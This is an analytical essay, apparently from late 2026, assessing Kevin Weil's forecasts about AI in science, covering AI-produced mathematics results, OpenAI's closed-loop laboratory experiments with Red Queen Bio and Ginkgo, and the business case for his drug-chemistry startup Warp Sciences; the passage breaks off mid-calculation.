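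The first result to impress mathematicians broadly came on 20 May, a month after Weil left. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid does slightly better, with about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. That exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that the same was true for every arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that δ can be 0.014.

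The model reached its result by replacing the ordinary grid with structures from algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem. It was a general-purpose model, not one OpenAI had built for mathematics. This time the company had outside mathematicians check the proof before announcing it. One of them, Bloom, asked whether the proof had taught people something new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes." eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* mentions Weil's deleted post, but the new claim held up. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and notes that mathematicians used related techniques to solve other problems within days.

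On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, produced by an internal version of its next model, Astra. They included solutions to three more Erdős problems and tighter limits on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the computing cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000, based on the prices the company charges customers for a model called Sol.

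On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed them four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27 per cent. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9 per cent and fully solved about 6 per cent. Tao's January estimate of one or two per cent was for open problems in general, whereas these were mostly major ones. A typical result took about as much computing as a ChatGPT Pro subscriber uses in three hours.

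One of the 372 concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Mathematicians had only been able to rule out zeros in slivers along the edges, which get thinner farther up and down the strip. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so by symmetry none lies within 1/8 of either edge. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). Tim Santens, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

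Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Problems, so within nine months AI had met the standard that Weil set in March. The proof also came exactly a year after he predicted profound changes within twelve months.

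djbinder, writing on the forum LessWrong, also tried to measure the whole wave. The analysis ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. The total for 1992 to 2025 was lower than that, and the best single year had produced four. Some people suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the top 300 problems, though, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

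OpenAI's models produced most of the main results, but Anthropic's produced the most famous one. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Google had reported advances too. Weil's team had hired mathematicians to improve OpenAI's models. Some of that work may have gone into the model behind the May proof, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the team. Anthropic's success also suggests that the progress didn't depend on anything unique to OpenAI for Science.

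A count of solved problems can exaggerate how far mathematics has advanced. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI capabilities, points out in *About FrontierMath* that results vary widely in significance. The stock of good problems is also limited. Willison (2026) quotes Tao's warning that AI companies are mining it "in a non-renewable fashion", and that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas if someone with a large computing budget can rush in and finish them.

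Most of the new proofs also seem to connect existing ideas. Leech and colleagues point out that the 7/8 paper describes its contribution as making two known methods work together. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, recognized one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems, and called those solutions "deeply creative". This fits what Weil said in January, that the models' strength was bringing in analogies from fields a specialist had never studied. Inventing a new field, the last item on his March list, would be much harder.

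### Why mathematics went first

A mathematician can check a proof without doing an experiment. This matters a great deal for a model that is usually wrong.

On the podcast, Weil gave the example of a model that solves a certain problem in 5 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct solution in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is slightly better than even for 14 attempts and 99.4 per cent for a hundred. But a hundred attempts also produce about 95 wrong answers, many of them plausible, so the method only works if someone can pick out the right answer with reasonable effort.

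In March that was still a problem, even in mathematics. Weil imagined running a model on all 700 or so unsolved Erdős problems. It might claim to have solved 200 and be right about 20 or 30, leaving mathematicians to find some 170 subtle errors. He hoped that Lean would help. It is a programming language for mathematics in which a proof passes only if a computer can confirm every step. A person still has to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove, but this is usually far less work than reading the proof. For the 7/8 result, the statement takes up nine lines and the paper 199 pages.

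By autumn much of this was routine. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for all ten of the August results and complete ones for 42 per cent of the October results. In November *Quanta Magazine*'s weekly column *Transformation* reported that AI's ability to translate ordinary proofs into a computer-checkable form was changing mathematics. Errors still got through, but they were found quickly. Within four days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others.

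Easy checking also helps with training. A company can give a model thousands of problems, reward the attempts that pass and repeat the process, all inside the data centre. OpenAI made a related point in May, when it called mathematics a "particularly clear testbed" for reasoning because the problems are precise and people can check the proofs.

Chemists, unlike mathematicians, have to check a model's suggestions in the lab. If a model proposes a hundred analogs and five are good, someone has to make and test them to find out which five. Making the methyl version of imatinib took four reactions. The test results are also less final than a proof, since a compound that works in a well may fail in a rat, and one that works in a rat may fail in a person. A good enough simulation would avoid some of these problems, and Weil said in March that researchers, including some at OpenAI, were thinking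 about how to build a virtual cell. He knew of no good one, called it "a pretty big moonshot" and wouldn't guess when it might arrive.

Weil told Accelerate Science Now that he had left particle physics partly because a theorist might wait decades for someone to build the collider that could test an idea. He went to work on software because he could release something and have a million people use it the next day.

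Proofs are easy to check, which helps explain why better models changed mathematics before chemistry. It isn't the full explanation, because people could check proofs just as easily in 2023, when the models were too weak for it to matter. This advantage makes the record in mathematics a poor guide to how fast laboratory science will move. It also supports the idea behind Warp, since a company that made experiments much cheaper would give chemists a little of the advantage mathematicians already have.

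### The forecasts in December 2026

**Weil's forecast that 2026 would be for science what 2025 was for software engineering was partly met.** Mathematics changed at least as much in 2026 as programming had in 2025, but programmers had used AI tools themselves, while the largest results in mathematics came from companies running models that outsiders couldn't use. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that for almost every October result, one AI agent worked from one prompt. Weil had told his Los Angeles audience that AI would give scientists "superpowers" and would not do all the work for them, but many mathematicians spent October reading about work they had no part in. The Association for Human Mathematics complained in a statement that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

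That reaction was far from universal. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) rejects the group's complaint, although he wants the companies to behave better. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results but expects some uses to follow once people understand the ideas in them. OpenAI has offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, which could bring everyday research closer to what Weil described. The original claim was about science as a whole, though, and none of this establishes that a biologist who avoids AI is now falling behind.

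**Weil's forecast of decades of progress in a few years can't be tested yet, because its deadline is 2030.** On djbinder's count, mathematicians and their models resolved more leading problems in six months than in the previous 34 years, far beyond the five- or sixfold acceleration Weil had in mind. But this is one measure, in the field where results are easiest to check, and the pace may drop once the models have solved the problems they can. The examples Weil gave in March were personalized medicine, cures for diseases and better materials for energy, all of which depend on experiments.

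Weil's forecast that robotic laboratories would run experiments designed by models has come true in a weak sense. By his March lecture, he could point to a working example, in which GPT-5.2 had planned 36,000 experiments for an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The stronger forecast, that this will become the normal way to do laboratory science, can't be tested yet because it still has no date.

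## What OpenAI's laboratory experiments showed

The Ginkgo run was the larger of two experiments in which OpenAI's models worked with a wet lab while Weil led the science team. OpenAI had published the other, run with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, two months earlier. Both used a closed loop in which a model proposed experiments, a laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to propose more. Warp plans a similar loop, but neither experiment involved making a new drug molecule.

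It is unclear how involved Weil's team was in either experiment. The graphic at the top of OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reads "OpenAI for Science", so the company at least presented the Red Queen Bio work under that name. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) quotes one OpenAI employee, Miles Wang, a member of the technical staff. For the Ginkgo work, Smith, Wong and colleagues' *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* credits Jerry Tworek, Ahmed El-Kishky and Tejal Patwardhan with conceiving the study on OpenAI's side, and Joy Jiao and Edmund Wong with running the model. The paper doesn't list their teams within OpenAI, and Weil is not an author.

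### Red Queen Bio and the cloning protocol

Biologists clone a gene by joining it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and getting bacteria to take up the ring. Each bacterium that takes it up can grow into a visible colony, so the colony count shows how well the procedure worked. GPT-5's task was to get more correct colonies from a fixed amount of DNA. The gene encoded a green fluorescent protein and the plasmid was pUC19, both widely used in laboratories. The baseline was HiFi assembly, a commercial kit whose enzymes trim the ends of the DNA so that matching strands can pair, then fill the gaps and seal the joins.

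GPT-5 proposed eight to ten versions of the joining reaction in each of five rounds, 44 in all. Scientists did the bench work, counted the colonies and uploaded the numbers. The best results went into the next prompt. The scientists answered clarifying questions but gave the model no other guidance.

The best reaction added two proteins to the kit. One, gp32, keeps loose single strands of DNA from tangling, and the other, RecA, helps a strand pair with its match. GPT-5's protocol cooled the mixture from 50°C to 37°C so that the proteins could work, then warmed it again so that they fell off and the kit's enzymes could finish. The reaction was 2.6 times as efficient as the baseline. It was less efficient without RecA, and also without both proteins, so the change in temperature alone doesn't explain the gain.

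GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways of getting the finished plasmid into the bacteria. The best was to spin the cells down in a centrifuge, throw away half the liquid and mix the cells back into the rest before adding the DNA. Biologists usually avoid handling these fragile cells so roughly, but the cells tolerated it, and efficiency rose 36-fold. With both changes, the scientists recovered 79 times as many correct clones as with the baseline.

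Most of the 79-fold gain therefore came from the cell-handling protocols. GPT-5 wrote all 13 in a single batch, before it had seen results for any of them. The closed loop, with its five rounds of feedback, produced only a 2.6-fold gain. Some of the apparent progress between those rounds was noise, because the scientists had measured each reaction only once. When they retested the top eight, many did worse than before, though the winner from the fifth round held up.

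The 79-fold gain doesn't make cloning 79 times faster, because a biologist who wants one correct plasmid needs only a few colonies, and the ordinary kit usually provides them. Extra colonies matter more to someone building a library of many thousands of variants. OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining reaction to replace the kit for most purposes, because the kit is simpler and more robust. The company also acknowledges that other researchers had concentrated cells in a similar way, at an earlier step.

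Wang told Axios that the work was a novel improvement but "not a foundational breakthrough". That seems fair, since OpenAI found no earlier cloning method that used the two proteins together, but biologists already knew both well.

Red Queen Bio and another company, Robot on Rails, also built a robot that could follow a protocol written in plain English. The robot ran the best protocol from the first round and got a 2.1-fold improvement over the baseline, compared with 2.4-fold when people ran it. But it produced only about a tenth as many colonies as people did. A robot that handles two protocols equally badly can still rank them correctly, but it would be less useful to a drug company that wanted the compound itself.

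### How the Ginkgo loop worked

At Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston, machines did most of the bench work. The goal was to reduce the cost of ingredients per gram of protein in cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. The process uses lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), DNA that encodes the protein, and a mixture of salts, sugars, amino acids and other reagents. These ingredients affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to work out by reasoning alone. The protein was always sfGFP, another green fluorescent protein. The model was the original GPT-5, released in August 2025, not the later GPT-5.2 that came up in Weil's March lecture.

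One turn of the loop went like this:

1. GPT-5 designed a plate of 384 tiny wells, with 78 recipes and four copies of each. The other wells were for controls and reference samples.
2. A program checked that the laboratory had the reagents, that the volumes were allowed and that the controls were in place. The team asked for twice as many designs as it needed, because some failed this check.
3. Ginkgo's software turned the design into instructions for the machines. Ginkgo's staff had written the underlying procedures, so GPT-5 could change the recipes but not the way the laboratory carried them out.
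4. Robotic arms and a moving track carried the plate between instruments, which added the liquids and then kept the plate warm, usually for 20 hours.
5. Another instrument measured how brightly each well glowed, and software converted the brightness into an amount of protein.
6. GPT-5 received the results, wrote a notebook entry about what it thought they meant, and designed the next plates.

People prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also changed the experiment as it went along:

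| Round | Plates | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Reworked some reagent solutions after GPT-5 noted that copies of the same recipe gave very different results |
| 2 | 32 | Gave GPT-5 the first round's results |
| 3 | 64 | Began adding reagents that GPT-5 had requested |
| 4 | 48 | Switched to a new plasmid and better lysate; gave GPT-5 a computer, web access, fuller data and a rival group's paper |
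| 5 | 62 | Little |
| 6 | 128 | Chose among GPT-5's designs with a scoring guide written by human experts |

Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the team changed so many things at once that nobody can say how much each contributed. Smith and colleagues attribute the jump to the combined changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasizes the computer, the web browser and the papers, and describes the laboratory changes only as "protocol improvements" that needed human oversight.

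The six rounds covered 480 plates and 29,527 different recipes. OpenAI's announcement gives more than 36,000 recipes and 580 plates for the same six rounds, but the paper gives those as the totals for the whole project. The project took six months, including two for the last three rounds. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design faults. In one, GPT-5 had made a unit conversion error, and every well contained only glucose and ribose.

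### What the 40 per cent measures

The best recipe made sfGFP for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, from a paper by Olsen and colleagues. These figures cover the lysate, DNA and reagents, but not the robots, the staff or the computing needed to run GPT-5.

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. A litre of Olsen's mixture cost $1,676 and yielded about 2.4 grams. The new mixture yielded 3.04 grams a litre at $422 a gram, which implies a cost of about $1,283 a litre. The mixture became 23 per cent cheaper and the yield rose by 27 per cent. Together, these changes account for the 40 per cent reduction in cost per gram.

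GPT-5 probably deserves little credit for the cheaper mixture. Based on the paper's reagent costs, reagents account for only about $64 of the $393 saved per litre. The rest came from using less lysate and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. Smith and colleagues say their reactions used fixed amounts of both as standard, so this saving seems to come from the set-up rather than the recipes GPT-5 was varying. GPT-5 may still have helped by finding recipes that gave a high yield with less lysate and DNA. But the staff had also improved the lysate, which could have raised the yield by itself.

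The $698 figure came from Olsen's published results. Ginkgo did not report making Olsen's recipe with its own lysate and plasmid, the simplest way to separate the effect of the recipe from that of better ingredients.

The record low cost also depends on the container. The robots screened recipes in 384-well plates, but the result of $422 a gram came from 2-millilitre tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. In the plates, the same recipe yielded 0.29 grams per litre, about a tenth as much. Another recipe did nearly as well in tubes, at $430 a gram, and yielded 0.72 grams per litre in plates. A laboratory that runs thousands of small reactions would probably prefer the second recipe.

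The team also tried one of its best recipes on twelve other proteins. Six were concentrated enough to show up on a standard gel, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI acknowledges that it has demonstrated the saving for only one protein.

### Better ideas or more experiments

GPT-5 may have found better recipes because its suggestions were better than those of earlier researchers, or because the robots let it test far more recipes than they could. If the number of experiments mattered most, a company with fast robots might do nearly as well with a cheap model or an ordinary statistical program. A better model would help even a slow laboratory if the quality of the suggestions mattered most.

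Trying more recipes can help a lot even when nobody learns anything. If the yields of randomly chosen recipes follow a bell curve, the best of 30 recipes will be about two standard deviations above the average, and the best of 30,000 about four. Real yields won't follow the curve exactly, but a search on Ginkgo's scale should find some very good recipes by luck.

Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, favours this explanation. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a summary of an interview with him, the model won by running experiments around the clock and testing many hypotheses at once, not by being smarter than scientists. Kelly sells automated laboratories, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the robots' role.

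Some evidence suggests that GPT-5's ideas helped too. Before it was given Olsen's paper, it had proposed several ingredients that turned out to be important to Olsen's savings, including cheaper building blocks for RNA. However, designs that seemed well reasoned didn't reliably lead to good recipes. In the first three rounds, another model, acting as a senior scientist, graded GPT-5's designs, but some of the best recipes came from designs with low grades. In the next two rounds, the team chose at random among the designs that passed the software check, and costs still fell.

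The Red Queen Bio experiment was much smaller, but it is better evidence that GPT-5 contributed useful ideas. The model proposed only 57 protocols across both parts, so it was far less likely to succeed just by trying many options.

Neither OpenAI experiment compared GPT-5 with other ways of choosing recipes in the same laboratory, with the same ingredients and number of wells. In a proper control, GPT-5 would choose the recipes for one group, and the recipes for the other groups would be chosen at random, by experienced biologists, or by Bayesian optimization. Bayesian optimization is a statistical method that predicts the result of each possible experiment, estimates how uncertain the prediction is, and picks experiments that look promising or informative. It would also be useful to give GPT-5 scrambled results, with each recipe's yield swapped for another's, which neither experiment did.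 If GPT-5 did just as well with scrambled results, it wasn't learning from the experiments.

A group at the University of Liverpool ran part of such a control in 2026. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues used a robotic laboratory to look for mixtures that produce hydrogen when exposed to light. A language model and a team of chemists each had 160 experiments. According to the summary in *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the chemists tried a wider range of mixtures and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two separate runs of the model. The model had kept to a narrow group of mixtures and made reasoning errors that only a human check caught.

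The model was much faster, though, needing about one hour of reasoning to the chemists' nearly 35 and getting through experiments twice as quickly. The chemists made better choices when the number of experiments was equal, but the model could have run more in the same amount of time. This fits Kelly's explanation, although the task was different and the study made only two runs with the model for comparison.

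Other researchers have tested language models on existing data, which costs less than running new experiments because a computer can look up each result. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tried the scrambling test on problems in genetics and molecular design. The models did no worse with scrambled results, and standard statistical methods consistently beat them.

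In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, on seven datasets. The models overreacted to results. They beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but no version was decisively better than the statistical baseline across all seven. Chemical knowledge was worth about one extra batch of experiments on average, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true benefit could be zero. The models kept choosing candidates close to ones they had already seen, even when their aim was to explore.

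Some results are more favourable to language models. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), also from Liverpool, found in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* that combining a language model with Bayesian optimization worked better than Bayesian optimization alone on two test problems. A language model alone did best when it chose one experiment at a time, whereas GPT-5 chose thousands in each of Ginkgo's rounds. In *LABO* (2026), another combined method, replacing the language model's predictions with random numbers made the search slower and the final result worse.

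None of these studies repeated the Ginkgo experiment, so the question remains open for that case. Together, they suggest that a model's knowledge helps most when there is little data, and that a statistical method should do much of the searching once results come in. Much of Ginkgo's gain probably came from the number of experiments and the improvements its staff made.

### From one protein to new small molecules

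Ginkgo's recipes were different mixtures of liquids the laboratory already had, and every successful well contained the same protein. The instrument could measure the protein's glow with everything else still in the well, so nobody had to purify it during the screen. In lead optimization, each analog is a different product that needs its own synthesis and purification, so a machine that can mix 78 protein recipes on a plate is not much closer to making 78 analogs.

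Bad chemistry proposals are also harder to rule out in advance. Ginkgo's software could check whether a recipe fitted in a well and used reagents the laboratory had. Chemists have no equally simple way to check whether a new four-step synthesis will work. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, tested 14 language models on simulated tasks from the whole design-make-test-analyze cycle. Planning syntheses and running closed loops were the two hardest areas. The model that did best at closed-loop optimization ranked twelfth overall, so a high overall score in chemistry may be a poor guide to which model should run a laboratory.

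Möller and colleagues came closer to drug chemistry with an automated system for organic synthesis. A language model set up and supervised a Bayesian optimization program, which raised the yield of a reaction from 30 to 59 per cent in 23 experiments over five days. Such an improvement would be valuable to a company making one compound in quantity, but it would help less in lead optimization, where chemists often need only a few milligrams of each analog and can accept a poor yield to move on to the next one.

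The testing half of the cycle is more like Ginkgo's work, since one procedure works for many compounds. But a faster testing laboratory would still have to wait for the chemists. It would also have to balance several properties, whereas GPT-5 only had to lower the cost per gram.

Because compounds are slow to make, a drug programme can't rely on running large numbers of experiments as Ginkgo did. A team that can make only a few hundred analogs has to choose them well, and the Liverpool result is a reason to keep experienced chemists helping to choose them.

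The difference in scale also affects Weil's argument that models need more experimental data. Smith and colleagues write that the Ginkgo project produced almost 150,000 data points in six months, enough in their view to support reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A laboratory that made 1,000 analogs a year and measured ten properties of each would need 15 years to collect as many. However, each of those measurements would probably teach a model more about drug chemistry than another measurement of how brightly a well glows.

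## Warp Sciences: founders, money, customers and the Chinese competition

At Warp Sciences, Weil is trying to make a different molecule every time, a step neither OpenAI experiment attempted. When the company launched in October 2026, it had about 20 people and a laboratory in South San Francisco, and Stanciuc reports that it had already bought robotic arms and AI chips. Weil gave two reasons for starting it. He argued that models can't do much for chemistry until they have far more experimental data, and he wants American drug companies to stop depending on Chinese contractors. The reasons are independent, since a laboratory in Shanghai could produce the data just as well.

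### The four founders

Weil is chief executive. His chief technology officer, Manohar Paluri, spent 14 years at Meta. He joined in 2012 as a computer vision researcher, according to Ramesh (2026), in *Indian American AI executive leaves Meta to co-found drug discovery startup*. He helped set up the company's AI research laboratory, worked on software that recognizes what is happening in images and videos, and later held senior roles in the organization behind Llama, Meta's family of language models. His video work is the most relevant to Warp, which plans to train its robots partly on recordings of chemists. Paluri announced he was leaving Meta in September, a month after the press reported that Weil was raising money.

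DJ Patil, the chief operating officer, was the first U.S. chief data scientist, a White House post, and then a founding executive at the health insurer Devoted Health. He has therefore worked with private data, which should help at a company whose customers consider their molecules secret.

Solomon Reisberg, whom Nexithon Technologies identifies as chief scientific officer, is the only founder with a career in chemistry. His former employer, Terremoto Biosciences, designs small molecules that form lasting bonds with their target proteins. He also knows the business from the customer's side and has described how much more a small American CRO charges than an overseas one.

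Navin Chaddha of Mayfield, one of Warp's investors, praised the founders' "clear understanding of customer pain points" in a blog post that Kumar quotes. Most of that understanding presumably comes from Reisberg.

### What customers would be buying

At first, people will do much of the making and testing of analogs. Ramesh writes that Warp's scientists will carry out customer projects while they help develop and check the automated equipment. An early customer would therefore be hiring a small American chemistry laboratory that is still developing its automation.

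For now, that laboratory could make roughly 500 new analogs a year if half of Warp's staff are chemists and each finishes about one a week. Stanciuc puts the number of versions needed per promising molecule in the hundreds or thousands, so this would supply only one or two programmes, and possibly less than one.

Warp won't own any drugs. Its customers will decide which molecules to pursue and will keep control of their programmes. This gives up the largest possible reward, because a contractor that helps find a drug worth billions normally gets only its fee. In return, Warp can earn money years before any of the molecules reaches a patient, and it doesn't lose its investment when a drug fails in a trial. It also avoids competing with the drugmakers it wants as customers, which would be less willing to send their best molecules to a laboratory working on rival treatments.

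The arrangement also has a drawback for Warp's AI research. In a closed loop, the model would ideally choose experiments whose results would improve it, including some that are likely to fail. But a customer pays for analogs that might become its drug and has no reason to buy twenty poor ones just to fill a gap in Warp's data, so Warp would have to pay for those itself.

Nexithon Technologies pointed out on 26 October that Warp had not disclosed a customer, and no drug company appears to have identified itself as one since. This is weak evidence that Warp has no customers. Contract laboratories often keep their clients' names confidential, and a biotech company may not want competitors to know it has a drug lead. Two of Warp's individual investors have connections that could bring in business. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, helped start Manas AI, a drug discovery company, and Brian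 Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase co-founded NewLimit, which works on ageing. Neither company has said it is using Warp.

A named customer would be useful evidence mainly if it ordered again. A drug company might order a dozen analogs from a new contractor out of curiosity, or because it knows an investor. A second, larger order would suggest that the first compounds arrived on time and were pure enough to test.

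### The $865 million valuation

Lightspeed Venture Partners led the $215 million investment, which valued Warp at $865 million including the new money and $650 million without it. If all of the money bought new shares, the investors received about 25 per cent of the company.

In August, Sunil reported that Weil was seeking a valuation of at least $750 million. It is unclear whether that figure included the roughly $150 million he hoped to raise. If it did, the company would have been worth $600 million before the investment, and he ended up with a slightly better price. If it didn't, he accepted $100 million less than he had wanted. Nexithon Technologies calls the round oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than Warp sought, but Weil may have used that demand to raise more money rather than to get a higher price.

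Two comparable deals suggest that Warp was not asking for a premium over other AI biology companies, although Nexithon Technologies writes that it was. Lila Sciences, which is also building automated laboratories, raised $235 million at a valuation of about $1.23 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Investors Bet $235 Million on Bringing AI to Scientific Research* (2025). Miles Wang, who worked on OpenAI's cloning experiment, was in talks in July to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a drug company with no name or product, according to Dina's *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (2026). Weil raised a similar amount but sold a larger share of his company than either deal implied. Investors may have valued Warp lower because contract research is usually less profitable than owning a successful drug.

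The funding comes to $10.75 million per employee, mostly because Warp raised the money so early. If each of the 20 employees cost $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, the funding would cover them for nearly 27 years. The investors must expect the company to hire many more people and spend heavily on equipment.

It is better to judge the valuation by how large the business would have to become to justify it. Suppose investors valued Warp, excluding its cash, at three times its annual sales, a reasonable multiple for a contract research company. To be worth $650 million, it would need sales of about $217 million a year. If it charged $250,000 for a year of a chemist's work, it would have to sell the equivalent of nearly 870 chemists' work each year. The multiple and the price are illustrative, but Warp could not reach that value with its present staff under any plausible assumptions. The investors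 are paying for a company that will either grow very large or use robots to let a few chemists do the work of many.

As Nexithon Technologies explains, conventional CROs profit from differences in wages, and their margins depend on keeping staff busy. A laboratory with no orders still has to pay its chemists. An automated one would have fewer salaries to cover but would have bought its robots in advance, so an idle month could hurt it just as badly.

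IVP, Lux Capital, Premji Invest, Menlo Ventures and 01 Advisors also invested. Dick Costolo, who co-founded 01 Advisors, ran Twitter while Weil was a senior executive there. Some of the money therefore came from people who already knew Weil, which helped them judge him as a manager but not necessarily his plan for automated chemistry.

The launch reports list Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, among Warp's angel investors, who put in their own money. OpenAI announced her appointment and Weil's on the same day in June 2024, and they were colleagues for almost two years. The reports don't give the size of her investment, and they don't mention OpenAI taking a stake in Warp, hiring it or promising it special access to models.

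Friar's involvement makes it somewhat less likely that Weil left OpenAI on terrible terms, because a serving executive would probably hesitate to back a former colleague the company regarded as an enemy. It also suggests that she saw no serious conflict between Warp and OpenAI's own business in drug research, though the two could compete if Warp ever sold its models. Her opinion on whether robots can do the chemistry deserves about as much weight as any other investor's, because her career has been in finance.

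### The argument about data

Weil's explanation for starting a laboratory company differs from the one he gave for his work at OpenAI. In January he argued that better models, built into scientists' everyday tools, would change science in 2026 as they had changed software engineering in 2025. By October he was saying that frontier models had not yet changed drug chemistry, and he blamed a lack of experimental data. With ten weeks of the year left, he had in effect conceded that his forecast would not come true in drug chemistry, the field he had just entered.

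He had hedged by predicting less change in the laboratory sciences than in mathematics. He had also been enthusiastic about robotic laboratories for months, as in the talk to founders that a16z speedrun summarized. But the model he described there needed no further training, because it could plan each experiment by reading earlier results, as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo. At Warp, Weil also wants to train the models on the results, so he now seems to think that the models lack knowledge of chemistry that better tools can't supply.

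Each explanation suited what Weil was promoting at the time. In January he was releasing Prism, a writing tool, and in October he was raising money for a laboratory. He may have learned something in between, but his change of mind is not independent evidence that data is the main obstacle.

Some other evidence supports it, including GPT-Rosalind's very small advantage over OpenAI's general model in medicinal chemistry. Norrsken VC's *The new infrastructure for molecular creation* argues that public chemistry datasets are small, company datasets are fragmented, and there is little data on what didn't work. Norrsken has invested in Onepot, another company that automates chemistry, so it has the same commercial interest as Weil. But its point about failures is widely accepted among chemists. Journals mostly publish reactions that succeeded, so a model trained only on those papers has little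 chance of learning when a reaction will fail, whereas Warp could record every failure.

Warp's data will be useful only if a model can learn general patterns from it, such as which chemical groups interfere with a reaction, and apply them to molecules nobody has made. Norrsken cites an estimate that about 10⁶⁰ drug-like molecules are possible. If Warp made 100,000 a year for a century, it would cover one part in 10⁵³ of them.

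The experience of large drug companies also counts against Weil's argument. They have decades of records on compounds they made and tested, far more than Warp will have for years, and those records have not transformed the field. Between 2019 and 2022, ten of them jointly trained models on their private test results in a project called MELLODDY, which kept each company's data hidden from the others, but predictions improved only modestly. Weil could still be right, because today's models are much stronger and the project concerned how molecules behave in tests, not how to make them. Still, this history suggests that Warp's synthesis data may be worth more than its test results, which resemble what its customers already have.

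Warp also needs permission to use the data. Weil told Bloomberg that some drugmakers worry about sharing sensitive information with Chinese contractors. They may also object to an American contractor training a model on their molecules and then using it to help a competitor. Warp has not published its contract terms. It might charge less to customers who allow training, or learn only from recordings of how the work was done, not the test results. But even a record of a failed reaction usually reveals what the chemist was trying to make, so a cautious customer could refuse both options.

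If many customers refuse, Warp will have trouble learning anything general. Nexithon Technologies notes that a model trained on one programme may not work well on the next, and that Warp therefore needs many programmes with enough in common. Warp would have to win its first customers on price, quality and speed before its models could offer them much.

### WuXi AppTec and the price of an analog

Warp's most important competitor is WuXi AppTec. Ge Li, a chemist who had trained and worked in the United States, founded it in 2000, and it is now far larger than Warp. In 2024 it had sales of more than $5 billion, nearly two-thirds of them to American customers, and it has reported making over 400,000 new compounds a year. Many of those are probably simpler than the analogs in a difficult lead optimization project, so the number isn't directly comparable to Warp's output.

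Lower wages are only part of WuXi's advantage. It can put a dozen chemists on a project at short notice and have them make different analogs in parallel. It keeps large stocks of starting materials, and it can test the compounds as well as make them. Most of its revenue comes from later work, mainly developing manufacturing processes and producing drugs in quantity, so a cheap discovery project can pay off years later if the customer's molecule succeeds and the customer stays. Warp's service ends before human trials, so the company has no manufacturing business to make up for low prices in discovery.

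In 2024 the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's main American trade group, surveyed 124 biotech companies and found that 74 per cent had contracts with Chinese providers of preclinical or clinical services, according to a Reuters report that Nexithon Technologies cites. The survey is evidence that many American companies are used to buying research from China, but it doesn't measure how much of that work is lead optimization. A company that ordered one animal study would count the same as one that had all its chemistry done in Shanghai. Companies that used Chinese contractors may also have been more likely to reply, because Congress was debating restrictions on these contractors that year.

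Contract laboratories negotiate their prices privately, so the size of the price gap between China and the United States is hard to establish. A rough calculation with assumed figures can show what Warp has to achieve. Suppose a customer pays $100,000 for a year of a chemist's work in China and $250,000 in the United States, and a chemist in either place makes 50 analogs a year. Each analog then costs $2,000 in China and $5,000 in the United States. To match the Chinese price, each of Warp's chemists would have to make 125 analogs a year, and more to cover the cost of the robots.

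Now suppose that Warp spends $100 million on a laboratory that lasts five years, or $20 million a year:

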